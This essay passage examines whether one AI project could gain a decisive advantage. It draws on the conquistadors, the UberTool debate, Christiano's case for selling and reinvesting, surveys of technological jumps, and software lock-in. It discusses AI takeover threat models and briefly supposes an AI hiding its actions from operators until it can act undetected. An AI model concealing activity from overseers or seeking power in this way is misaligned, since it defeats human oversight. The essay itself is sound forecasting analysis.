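- **Disunity.** Cortés defied his superiors, Pizarro's followers fought a civil war, and Albuquerque took Malacca against a rival's orders. AI systems might also compete fiercely with each other and still take power from humans.

### The dispute over the conquests

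Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Europeans brought smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus to populations with no immunity. Barnett added that this would explain why Portugal took only ports in Asia, where disease gave it no such advantage.

Kokotajlo replied that disease had weakened the American empires but had not made them small. If a force conquers a region 10,000 times its size after disease has cut that region's power by 90 per cent, it has still defeated something 1,000 times its size. Another reader took Barnett to be saying that a society which loses nine-tenths of its people can no longer organise itself, so its power might fall by 99.9 per cent or more. A fall of 99.9 per cent would leave the region only ten times as strong as the invaders. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to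 "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

The order of events in Mexico partly supports each side. Cortés captured the emperor before smallpox arrived, so disease cannot explain how he got so close to power. But the Aztecs then drove him out of their capital, and he took it only after the epidemic, with a vastly larger army of allies. Smallpox killed many of those allies too, so the epidemic was not purely an advantage to him. The effect of disease is harder to separate out in Peru, where the epidemic was already under way when Pizarro arrived.

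Other readers thought Kokotajlo had understated the technological gap. One cited a military historian who put Native American military technology thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe and Asia. Another pointed out that European infantry took centuries to learn how to stop a heavy cavalry charge, and the Incas had no time to learn. Kokotajlo had described the Aztecs and Spanish as similar "on paper" because both were feudal societies, though he granted that steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Americas. His critics have the stronger argument here. The American cases show that a small force with a very large advantage in weapons can bring down an empire. Only Albuquerque's case is good evidence of what a slight advantage can do, and his gains were much smaller.

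In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had at least 80 native allies for every Spaniard, and many of them had their own reasons to destroy the Aztecs. Calling this a conquest by a few hundred men leaves out nearly the whole army. Kokotajlo accepted these facts but thought they helped his case, because an AI would recruit allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI that had advised one side turning out to be in charge at the end.

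That answer is fair for an AI that wants power, but weaker for the general claim that a technical lead becomes domination. Cortés needed enemies of the Aztecs who were ready to revolt and who misjudged what he would do to them afterwards. Kokotajlo himself thought that if the Aztecs had been able to watch the Spanish in Europe and the Caribbean for twenty years, they would probably have crushed Cortés and much larger invasions after him. Governments and rival companies are already watching the leading AI projects, and many of their staff have read about scenarios like these.

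Another critic drew on the historians Matthew Restall and J. C. Sharman to question whether the Spanish and Portuguese had conquered as much as is usually believed. On this account, Cortés and Pizarro toppled young and unpopular empires, but most people in those regions did not come under Spanish control until much later. The Spanish had far more trouble with the Maya, who had no single empire to seize. The Portuguese became one minor power among many in the Indian Ocean and achieved little in Japan and less in China.

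Kokotajlo answered that what matters is how long the losers keep a realistic chance of expelling the newcomers. If they lose that chance within a few years, it makes little difference that full control takes another century. This is a sensible way to think about AI, since people might still be running most things when it becomes too late to stop a takeover. But it makes the timing harder to judge. Manco Inca came close enough to expelling the Spanish, several years after Pizarro's arrival, that the Inca clearly had not lost their chance in 1532.

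Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of choosing only successes. He argued that three conquerors from one small corner of Europe, in the same few decades, were too many for coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He had also guessed, with only Cortés and Pizarro in mind, that something similar must have happened elsewhere at about that time. He then went looking and found Albuquerque, whom he had never heard of.

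The prediction deserves some credit, but he was looking for another success and stopped when he found one. A fairer count would include the Maya, Japan and China, and would treat Cortés and Pizarro as less than two independent cases, because Pizarro learned from Cortés. One clear example is enough to show that an attacker can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, and the conquests provide that, but they are much weaker evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

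### From 30 years to a few months

The year before, Kokotajlo had taken Christiano's estimate of the speed of a soft takeoff and put the chance at "30%+" that one project or AI would still gain the ability to take over the world. He thought a human project might well choose not to, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI. As he first stated it, before he found the flaw in one of its key steps, the argument had five premises:

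1. Since industrialisation, the strongest state has several times been able to conquer the whole world as it stood 30 years earlier.
2. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years is worth as much as 30 years were then.
3. A leading project can widen its lead by hoarding its discoveries, even though the rest of the world together discovers more.
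4. Leaks and spying will not speed up nearly as much as research does.
5. Neither will the pressure to make money, so the leader can afford to keep its discoveries to itself.

For the first premise, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players so that a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He also argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

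The weapons examples are strong evidence about battles, but while a new type of warship may sink an old fleet, it cannot govern the country that built the fleet. No state has ever fought the world as it was 30 years earlier, so the premise rests on imagined wars. The conquistadors' victories in the Americas do not support it either, because their advantage was much larger than 30 years of industrial progress, and they were also helped by epidemics and huge allied armies. When the two sides' weapons were closer, as in the Indian Ocean, the winner took harbours rather than whole countries.

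The second premise depends heavily on the speed of progress. To match a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution, a project three years ahead needs progress to be 10 times as fast as it was then. A project one year ahead needs it to be 30 times as fast, and one six months ahead needs 60. Kokotajlo thought that a gap of about a year was normal between technology projects and imagined it shrinking to six months during the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they equal only 5 to 50 years. The leads he considered typical match a 30-year lead only towards the faster end of his range of speeds.

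His third premise answers the objection that no project can discover more than everyone else combined. In his model, each project can use every published discovery plus those it has kept secret. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, the leading project makes 10 and its nearest rival makes 9, and both keep theirs secret. After five years the leader can use 550 discoveries, the rival 545 and everyone else 500. The leader is ahead despite making fewer than a tenth of the discoveries, but its lead of five over its rival seems too small for world domination. For that gap to matter, either those five discoveries must be very important or each discovery must speed up the search for the next. Kokotajlo expected AI research to speed itself up in this way, which brings his argument back to Yudkowsky's bond.

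Historical cases give little reason to think a leader can keep its technology secret. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad anyway. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. That supports the idea that a follower can know a great deal and remain years behind. But part of the Soviet delay came from the need for scarce materials and large factories, while a rival that steals a trained AI model needs only enough computers to run it. Kokotajlo was not very confident that an AI project would leak less, since AI might make spying either easier or harder.

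On funding, he cited DeepMind, which in 2019 had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. This shows that investors will fund years of research without a return. But DeepMind was publishing much of its work at the time, so the example does not show that they would also fund years of unpublished research.

The great powers of the industrial era kept each other in check, and Kokotajlo acknowledged that none of them got 30 years ahead of the rest. Europeans gained their advantage over the Aztecs and Incas during thousands of years without contact, and humans gained theirs over chimpanzees while genes could not pass between the two species. Competing AI projects have no such separation unless the leader can create it through secrecy. Kokotajlo considered whether the leader's rivals might respond by sharing research with each other and shutting the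 leader out. He thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. If such a coalition succeeded, he argued, it would in effect be another project and might gain a decisive advantage of its own.

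## The view that advantages leak and spread

Forecasters who expect advantages to spread doubt that a leader's rivals would need to organise a coalition. Christiano thought any such coalition would look much like the existing world economy, in which companies share their discoveries by selling them to one another. On this view, secrecy is most dangerous to the group that practises it.

### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

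Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, relies on secrecy for its whole plan. In the posts collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes these relations form a loop, in which A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and each tool helps a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly. UberTool's founders believe they have found such a set, and they want to spend millions of dollars improving it over many rounds. They may sell a few minor patents, but nothing more important until they are ready to dominate most industries.

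Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains. He said he would also be suspicious if the founders talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a tool would not think about their return on investment.

Engelbart's laboratory was the closest real case Hanson knew of. Engelbart saw early on that computer tools would be unusually good at improving one another, and knew in some detail what they would look like. Yet Hanson saw no sign that the mouse, hypertext and other inventions had made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, by the time it lost its funding.

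Hanson thought Engelbart's team lacked the large community whose many small insights make most tools effective, rather than some crucial idea. He doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. A company that keeps its tools secret cuts itself off from that community. Hanson could think of small teams that had suddenly gained a great deal of power, but none that had done it with tools that improved each other.

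He takes a similar view of minds. He told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, no single secret could put one AI project far ahead of the others.

Engelbart is a weak test of the UberTool plan because he never tried to carry it out. He demonstrated his best work in public instead of hiding it, and he never suggested that his team might take over the world. His failure may also have had ordinary causes. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a team in his position would have needed luck, marketing, good timing and good management, and suspected that business sense was a weak point. The case shows that a team can be years ahead in ideas and gain very little from it, but not what would have happened to a well-funded team that kept those ideas to itself.

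### Why better tools did not make better toolmakers

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried the UberTool plan, but for a different reason. He argued that Engelbart's tools did little for the most important part of the work, which people did in their heads.

Engelbart had written enthusiastically about how much easier writing would become once people could cut and paste text. Yudkowsky imagined that Engelbart had overestimated, by a factor of ten, how much of a writer's effort goes into dealing with the typewriter, so that an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. Writers spend most of their effort thinking of good sentences and arguments, which a mouse does not make easier.

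A runaway lead also requires each improvement to make the next one easier. Yudkowsky's counterexample was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If programmers run it on its own code, it may become 50 per cent faster, but only once, because the extra speed does not help it find further improvements. He imagined a company whose tools make its staff 50 per cent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent:

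1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

The company's staff become about two-thirds more productive, which is not enough to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many people. The company also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that a company in this position might as well sell its product.

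In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky doubted that computer science would be much less advanced if nobody had invented the mouse. He expected any loss to come mostly from fewer people using computers, which would have reduced investment in them. Hanson asked whether he really thought modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50 per cent gain would not matter to his argument unless the workers used it to create further gains.

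The two men largely agreed about ordinary tools but disagreed about what would happen if the tool were itself a mind. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to take over more and more of the intellectual work done by outsiders would no longer need them, so its improvements could feed back into nearly everything it used. One reader pointed out that a computer mouse left alone overnight will not write Windows XP, whereas a self-improving AI could keep working without anyone's help. Hanson asked why the AI would be so much more independent than a team with self-improving tools. The answer depends on how much outside work the AI still needs. If it writes excellent code but must wait for other companies to make its chips, its builders are still in roughly Engelbart's position.

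### To hoard or to sell

Christiano's case against Kokotajlo is about money. He objected that Kokotajlo's model, in which the project with the most secret discoveries is always ahead, makes secrecy look free. Companies let others use their technology because the others pay for it, and they spend the money on developing more technology. His argument has four steps:

1. A project that discovers something valuable can sell it or keep it for internal use.
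2. If it sells, it can spend the revenue on computers, staff and other companies' technology.
3. If it hoards, it still has to buy most of these things, but with less money.
4. The hoarder therefore falls behind competitors who sell and reinvest.

Suppose two projects each start with a budget of $1 billion a year. One keeps its technology to itself, and its backers continue to give it $1 billion a year. The other sells its technology, and its budget grows by 50 per cent a year. After four years the seller is spending about $5 billion a year, and the first project has lost its lead unless its secrets are worth more than the difference.

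Christiano made an exception for a project that already accounts for a large part of the world economy, since it has less to gain from trading with everyone else. Few projects are close to that size. Another commenter noted that a project spending a billion dollars a year was about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the whole, while a great power might need to double only three times. Kokotajlo replied that income is a poor measure of who can take over, and again cited Cortés.

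He also argued that Christiano was right only in the long run, because investors who already tolerated years of losses might be even more patient if they expected an enormous prize. He added that armies routinely keep their technology secret, as do some companies in very competitive industries. Christiano answered that AI projects could hold off on selling their technology because they did not yet have much worth selling. Once their technology had a large effect on the economy, projects that traded would progress radically faster than those that used their discoveries only in-house.

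Wei Dai, a computer scientist who joined the exchange, saw another problem with relying on patient investors. If AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he guessed that at least a tenth of world output would go into AI research. Even Google could not keep up without some short-term profit. Kokotajlo found this persuasive. In such a boom, people who could afford the leading project one year would be poor a few years later compared with those who had invested in companies that were selling products. If total spending on AI doubled every year and a hoarder's budget stayed the same, its share would fall to an eighth of its starting level in three years.

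Kokotajlo then suggested that a government could avoid the problem by taxing the whole economy and giving the money to a secret project. The project's funding would grow as fast as everyone else's, however little it sold. Christiano did not object. He thought a major power might well pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo replied that their views were closer than they had seemed, because he also considered a decisive advantage much more likely if a state was involved. Christiano's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a company could dominate the world by hoarding its technology, but a much weaker one if a state does the hoarding.

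Wei Dai also pointed out that a company can make money from its technology while keeping it secret, as Google does with its search algorithms. An AI company could likewise sell services without sharing the underlying software, and could stop customers from using those services for AI research. Kokotajlo agreed that any company able to do this would. Leading AI companies now charge for access to models whose workings they keep secret. This lets a company keep its secrets without giving up as much revenue, but it does not by itself put the company further ahead, since rivals can do the same.

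Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed about spying. Kokotajlo thought leaks would favour the leader, because a whole economy leaks more than one company does. Christiano doubted that the extra protection a project gained by withdrawing from trade would make up for the lost business. Other commenters debated whether thieves could make good use of stolen software before it was out of date. One thought that thieves a few months behind might not learn to use it as skilfully as its creators in that time. Another expected people to learn faster as innovation sped up.

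Much of this depends on what drives AI progress. Christiano stressed computing power, energy and data, which money can buy, while Kokotajlo gave more weight to a few talented people talking to each other. Kokotajlo asked whether a project might pull ahead even on Christiano's assumption, by owning the most computers. Christiano replied that owning more than everyone else combined would take a large fraction of the world's spending, and that such a project would be better described as a coalition of states. He argued that having somewhat more than the next-largest project would be decisive only if size brought extraordinary benefits, in which case investors would have made a huge mistake by not funding a bigger project sooner.

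### How often technology jumps

Selling and reinvesting works best if AI becomes valuable gradually, because companies then have something to sell at every stage. Christiano expected this kind of "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He argued that slightly weaker systems would come before any extremely powerful one and would already have transformed the economy.

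In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects that an earlier system can have 95 per cent of a later system's technology and less than 10 per cent of its effect. He could think of no earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's value. Nor was there a currency, launched a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas, that handled a tenth as many transactions. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played. An AI might also face a threshold in what it could get away with. If it could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing from its operators, it would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

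Yudkowsky also mentioned chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano had answered that natural selection did not optimize chimpanzees for usefulness the way engineers optimize AI. He expected things to improve more smoothly when people work directly on improving them.

Researchers can check that expectation against the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) surveys sudden jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length and explosives. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, collected historical data and estimated the earlier rate of progress. They measured each jump by how many years early it came at that rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been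 improving by two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

They called a jump substantial if it was worth at least 10 years, large if it was worth at least 100, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. They found 88 substantial jumps. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused those 14.

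| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
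| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

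Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one large, robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to have them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately examines 50 technologies and finds big jumps in 12. It guesses that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests, which would be four of the 50, or 8 per cent. A commenter on the post found this estimate reasonable but thought it might be too high.

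The two AI trends in the survey were smooth. Chess programs never jumped ahead by even 10 years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI, was not a jump of that size either, although the survey had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.

Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but they do happen, and the reasons for them are relevant to AI. Several depended on a threshold, according to Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*. Aeroplanes steadily improved in speed and range, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly all the way. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Anyone who had compared the trends in rocket and aircraft speeds could have predicted a similar jump when missiles first crossed an ocean. Nuclear weapons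 also had a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. They also exploited a newly discovered source of energy, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion developing them. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the strength of TNT, whereas the first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

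However, a jump in a technology does not always give its owner a lasting lead over rivals. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. She ran at a loss for years until her owners sold her, and her new owners used her to lay the second telegraph cable. The Paris Gun could hit a city 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit much smaller targets. Within two years of discovering a new family of superconductors in 1986, researchers had found several better ones. Even the atomic bomb gave its first owner a monopoly for only four years. The survey gives some support to people who expect AI to progress smoothly, but more to those who think a leader can make a huge jump and still not gain lasting control.

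### Who gained from the industrial revolutions

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that, over several decades, a country gains more by outpacing its rivals in spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by dominating a few new industries. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people can keep improving, use in many industries and combine with other inventions. Many scholars had assumed that countries rise by earning monopoly profits from a few new industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals.

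His first case is Britain in the late eighteenth century. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he describes Henry Cort's invention of a cheap way to make wrought iron. Iron goods did not make up a large share of British exports or bring in large monopoly profits. The process contributed to growth mainly after about 1815, when manufacturers had learned to make precise machines from iron and used them in many industries. Britain did well because it had many mechanics and engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

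Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain with the help of machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Britain, France and Germany were scientifically more advanced and built sophisticated machine tools, but American manufacturers used machine tools more widely. Ding attributes this to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, while Germany trained plenty but concentrated on theory and gave them few links to industry. The Morrill Act created a university in every American state and required it to teach the mechanical arts. By Ding's count, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries that people usually credit with making the United States the world's leading economy.

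His third case is Japan, which led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and quickly, and American productivity rose sharply in the 1990s. This is the most useful case for testing the theory because Japan had what the older view said a country needed but did not become the leading economy.

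Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, largely accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to who invents first, but they are less sure that anyone can use Ding's theory to make predictions. Daniel Drezner, a specialist in international politics, objects that it works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which inventions will become general-purpose technologies. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly want Ding to specify beforehand which kinds of training system work, so that he does not call a system effective just because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he has not specified this. The systems have ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, though he maintains that they all gave many more people the necessary engineering skills.

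David Kang, another political scientist, offers a simpler explanation for Japan. Its population was far smaller than America's, so its economy could hardly have become larger. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match its economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71 per cent of America's, whereas China's is about 65 per cent today. Japan's output per person reached about 85 per cent of America's. Japan did come close, but it would have had to become much richer per person than the United States to overtake it, so its failure is only moderate support for Ding's theory.

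Ding's history is good evidence that inventing a technology first doesn't guarantee keeping its benefits, but weaker evidence that the benefits spread evenly. The United States used other countries' inventions to become the world's leading economy, so the spread of knowledge between countries helped one of them pull ahead. But this took decades, and the lead was an economic one that left the other great powers independent.

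AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did. In 2022 Ding thought that if AI followed their pattern, it might not affect national productivity growth until about four decades after the advances of the 2010s. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers unusually quickly and could spread by copying itself. The countries Ding studied had to train thousands of engineers before they could use a new technology widely. If AI systems could do much of that engineering, a country could adopt them without waiting to train a generation of engineers. That would shorten the delay for the leader, but also for any follower that could obtain the systems.

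## How operating systems, web servers and cloud platforms spread

Software can spread faster than machine tools did because a firm can make millions of copies of a finished program at very little cost. Finding users is harder, because people tend to choose software that others already use or that their other programs already run on. The infrastructure comparison is based on a handful of programs that overcame this difficulty. Almost everyone now depends on them, often without knowing it.

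These programs differ in who controls them. In the late 1990s Microsoft's Windows operating system ran on nearly every personal computer, and Microsoft set its price and the terms on which computer makers could install it. Linux, another operating system, now runs most web servers, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and, as the core of Android, most smartphones. No company can raise its price or take it away, because its licence allows anyone to copy it, change it and pass it on. Software can therefore become universal whether or not an owner controls it, and one cannot tell which from its market share.

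### How users get locked in

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, explained how a market can settle on one technology and stay with it even if another would have served people better. He had worked out the model in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose technology A or technology B and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both technologies improve as more people adopt them. Each person compares what the two are worth at that moment:

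payoff = personal preference + r × number of people already using it

Here r is the value that each existing user adds. Arthur allowed the two groups to have different rates, but a single rate makes the arithmetic easier. Someone who prefers B will choose A anyway once A is far enough ahead:

users of A − users of B > (preference for B − preference for A) / r

Suppose people who prefer B value it at 50 and A at 30, and each existing user of a product adds 2 to its value (r = 2). These people will choose A only if it leads by more than 10 users (20 / 2). If A has 24 users and B has 14, both are worth 78 to the next such person (30 + 48 and 50 + 28). If A has 25 users, it is worth 80 and B is still worth 78, so this person chooses A. Everyone after that also chooses A, and its lead can only grow.

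Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the margin by one. If A's supporters have an equally strong preference, the market locks in when either technology gets 11 users ahead, which takes 121 adopters on average. Chance settles the outcome sooner when people gain more from using what others use. If r is 4 instead of 2, a margin of 6 is enough, and the average falls to 36 adopters.

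An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Stronger preferences improve the odds, so if A's supporters had a gap of 40 while B's still had a gap of 20, A would win about two times in three. After lock-in, a small subsidy for the loser has no effect, because the next buyer still gets more from the winner. Arthur also noted that both technologies can survive if the benefits of adoption level off before either gets far enough ahead.

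Arthur's model of lock-in assumes that nobody owns the two competing technologies and anyone can use them, so nobody can cut a price or strike a deal to attract users. In his simplest example, cars have just arrived on an island and drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone ends up on the same side, but nobody owns that side or can charge for using it. Lock-in explains how a standard becomes universal, but whether anyone controls the standard depends on facts outside the model, such as patents, licences and secret source code.

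The first company in a market is also not always the one ahead when the market locks in. *W. Brian Arthur*, a Santa Fe Institute page about his work, cites Facebook and Google as companies that got ahead of their rivals and went on to dominate. Facebook started later than Myspace, and Google started later than Yahoo and AltaVista.

### How often lock-in does harm

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects but doubt that they often leave people with the wrong technology. They point out that an early choice may last for decades and be as good as any other, or may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They count lock-in as a market failure only if something better was available, people knew or could have found out about it, and they had a practical way to get it.

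Liebowitz and Margolis test this on one of Arthur's examples, in which the first person to adopt A gets 10 and the first to adopt B gets 4. B improves faster and becomes the better choice after 30 adoptions, yet in Arthur's account everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if the benefits depend on how many people eventually join, and everyone can see that more than 30 will, they should all choose B from the start. If nobody knows that B will improve, choosing A is bad luck. For the outcome to be both harmful and avoidable, someone must know that B is better but fail to profit from it. That person could buy the rights to B, pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones, much as a landowner might offer low rents to the first firms in a new business district.

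Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS reached American shops in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. By mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis found no consistent difference in picture quality, although people often cite the outcome as a victory for the worse product. VHS had a larger cassette, and the first American VHS machines recorded for four hours when Betamax recorded for two, which mattered to buyers who wanted to tape whole films and football games.

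This is good evidence against the usual story about Betamax, and it shows that users can abandon an early leader even when they benefit from having the same format as their friends. It does not show that they can do so at any time. Few households owned a recorder in 1977, so Sony's lead was probably still small enough to overcome. People switching to a better format in 1990 would have had to replace both their machines and their tapes.

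The solution that Liebowitz and Margolis propose also has a drawback for users. An investor who pays people to adopt a technology will want the money back later, and can get it only by keeping some control over the technology. The better product may then win, but its owner can charge more for it once people depend on it.

### Windows and the programs written for it

Microsoft got its start in operating systems because IBM chose MS-DOS for its first personal computers in 1981. Windows followed in 1985 as a layer of icons and menus on top of MS-DOS, and Windows 95 made it far more popular. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's 1999 *Findings of Fact* in the government's case against Microsoft put the company's share of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs at over 90 per cent in every year of the previous decade, and at least 95 per cent most recently. Even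 with Apple's computers included, its share was well above 80 per cent.

The judge said this lead was stable because of what he called the applications barrier to entry. People buy an operating system mainly for the programs that run on it. Developers write first for the system with the most users, because adapting a program to another system takes time and money. Each group therefore waits for the other before moving to a new system. In Arthur's terms, Windows users benefited from one another mostly indirectly, through the programs they attracted.

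| Operating system | Programs available | Position in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | More than 70,000 | At least 95 per cent of Intel-compatible PCs |
| Mac OS | More than 12,000 | Ran only on Apple's own, more expensive computers |
| IBM's OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | 10 per cent of Intel-compatible PCs at its peak |
| BeOS | About 1,000 | About 750,000 users, nearly all of whom also had Windows |

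IBM's failure is the best evidence for the barrier, because IBM was rich and had long experience selling computers. It launched OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spent tens of millions of dollars to attract developers and to copy some of the Windows interfaces, which programs use to connect to the system, so that Windows programs would run on OS/2 unchanged. But Windows had thousands of interfaces and Microsoft kept adding more, so IBM could never catch up. In 1996 it stopped trying to persuade developers and sold OS/2 mainly to banks and other large customers, at about two and a half times the price of Windows 98.

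Microsoft argued on appeal that no buyer needs 70,000 programs. In *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit answered that buyers want some assurance that the programs they may need later will exist. The court accepted that Microsoft might have won its position fairly, through foresight or a better product. But it found that the barrier protects a dominant system regardless of its quality, so Microsoft could hold off even a superior newcomer. This is close to the kind of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis consider rare, although the court did not find that any rival was better.

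Microsoft's lead on personal computers has lasted more than forty years, counting from MS-DOS. Apple has taken some of the market since 1999, but most desktop and laptop computers still run Windows. Microsoft lost its place as the main supplier of operating systems when much computing moved to phones. Android overtook Windows in 2017 by StatCounter's measure of web use across all devices.

Microsoft dominated PC operating systems but failed to extend that dominance to phones. It launched Windows Phone in 2010 and bought Nokia's handset business in 2014 for several billion dollars, most of which it wrote off the following year. Developers were already writing for the iPhone and Android, and few bothered with a third system. This was the same cycle that had kept IBM out of personal computers.

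### Netscape, Internet Explorer and the antitrust case

Windows helped Microsoft much more in web browsers. Netscape released its browser, Navigator, in December 1994, and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. The figures that Microsoft used in its own planning, as the US District Court for the District of Columbia reports them, show how quickly the positions changed:

| Date | Navigator's share of use | Internet Explorer's share of use |
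|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Above 80 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| November 1997 | 55 per cent | 36 per cent |

In the second half of 1997, 57 per cent of new browser users chose Microsoft's Internet Explorer and 39 per cent chose Netscape's Navigator. Internet Explorer passed Navigator in overall use soon afterwards, so Netscape's lead lasted about four years.

Browsers mattered to Microsoft because they threatened the applications barrier. Netscape's Navigator had its own programming interfaces and ran on several operating systems. If developers could write whole programs for Navigator instead of Windows, those programs would run just as well on a Mac, and people would have much less reason to insist on Windows. The judge thought this would take years, since no browser in 1999 could support a full word processor, but Microsoft had already acted in the summer of 1995, when it offered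 to leave the Mac browser market to Netscape if Netscape would stop competing with it on Windows.

When Netscape refused, Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away, built it into Windows and made deals with computer makers and internet providers that kept Navigator out of the easiest routes to new users. It also threatened to cancel Mac Office, its suite of office programs for Apple's computers. About 90 per cent of Mac owners who used an office suite used Microsoft's, and Apple was doing so badly in 1997 that losing it might have put the company out of business. That August, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers, and Microsoft agreed to keep producing Mac Office for at least five years. Some months later, the Microsoft executive in charge of Mac Office wrote of Apple's obligations that "we can use Office as a club".

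The judge acknowledged that Internet Explorer had improved a great deal and that being free had helped it, but he found that browser market shares would have changed far less if Microsoft had not used its monopoly. This is strong evidence that a company can extend its dominance from one layer of software to another. Microsoft had three means of doing so that few companies have: it controlled what came installed on nearly every new PC, it could afford to forgo browser revenue for years, and it owned programs that its competitor's partners could not do without.

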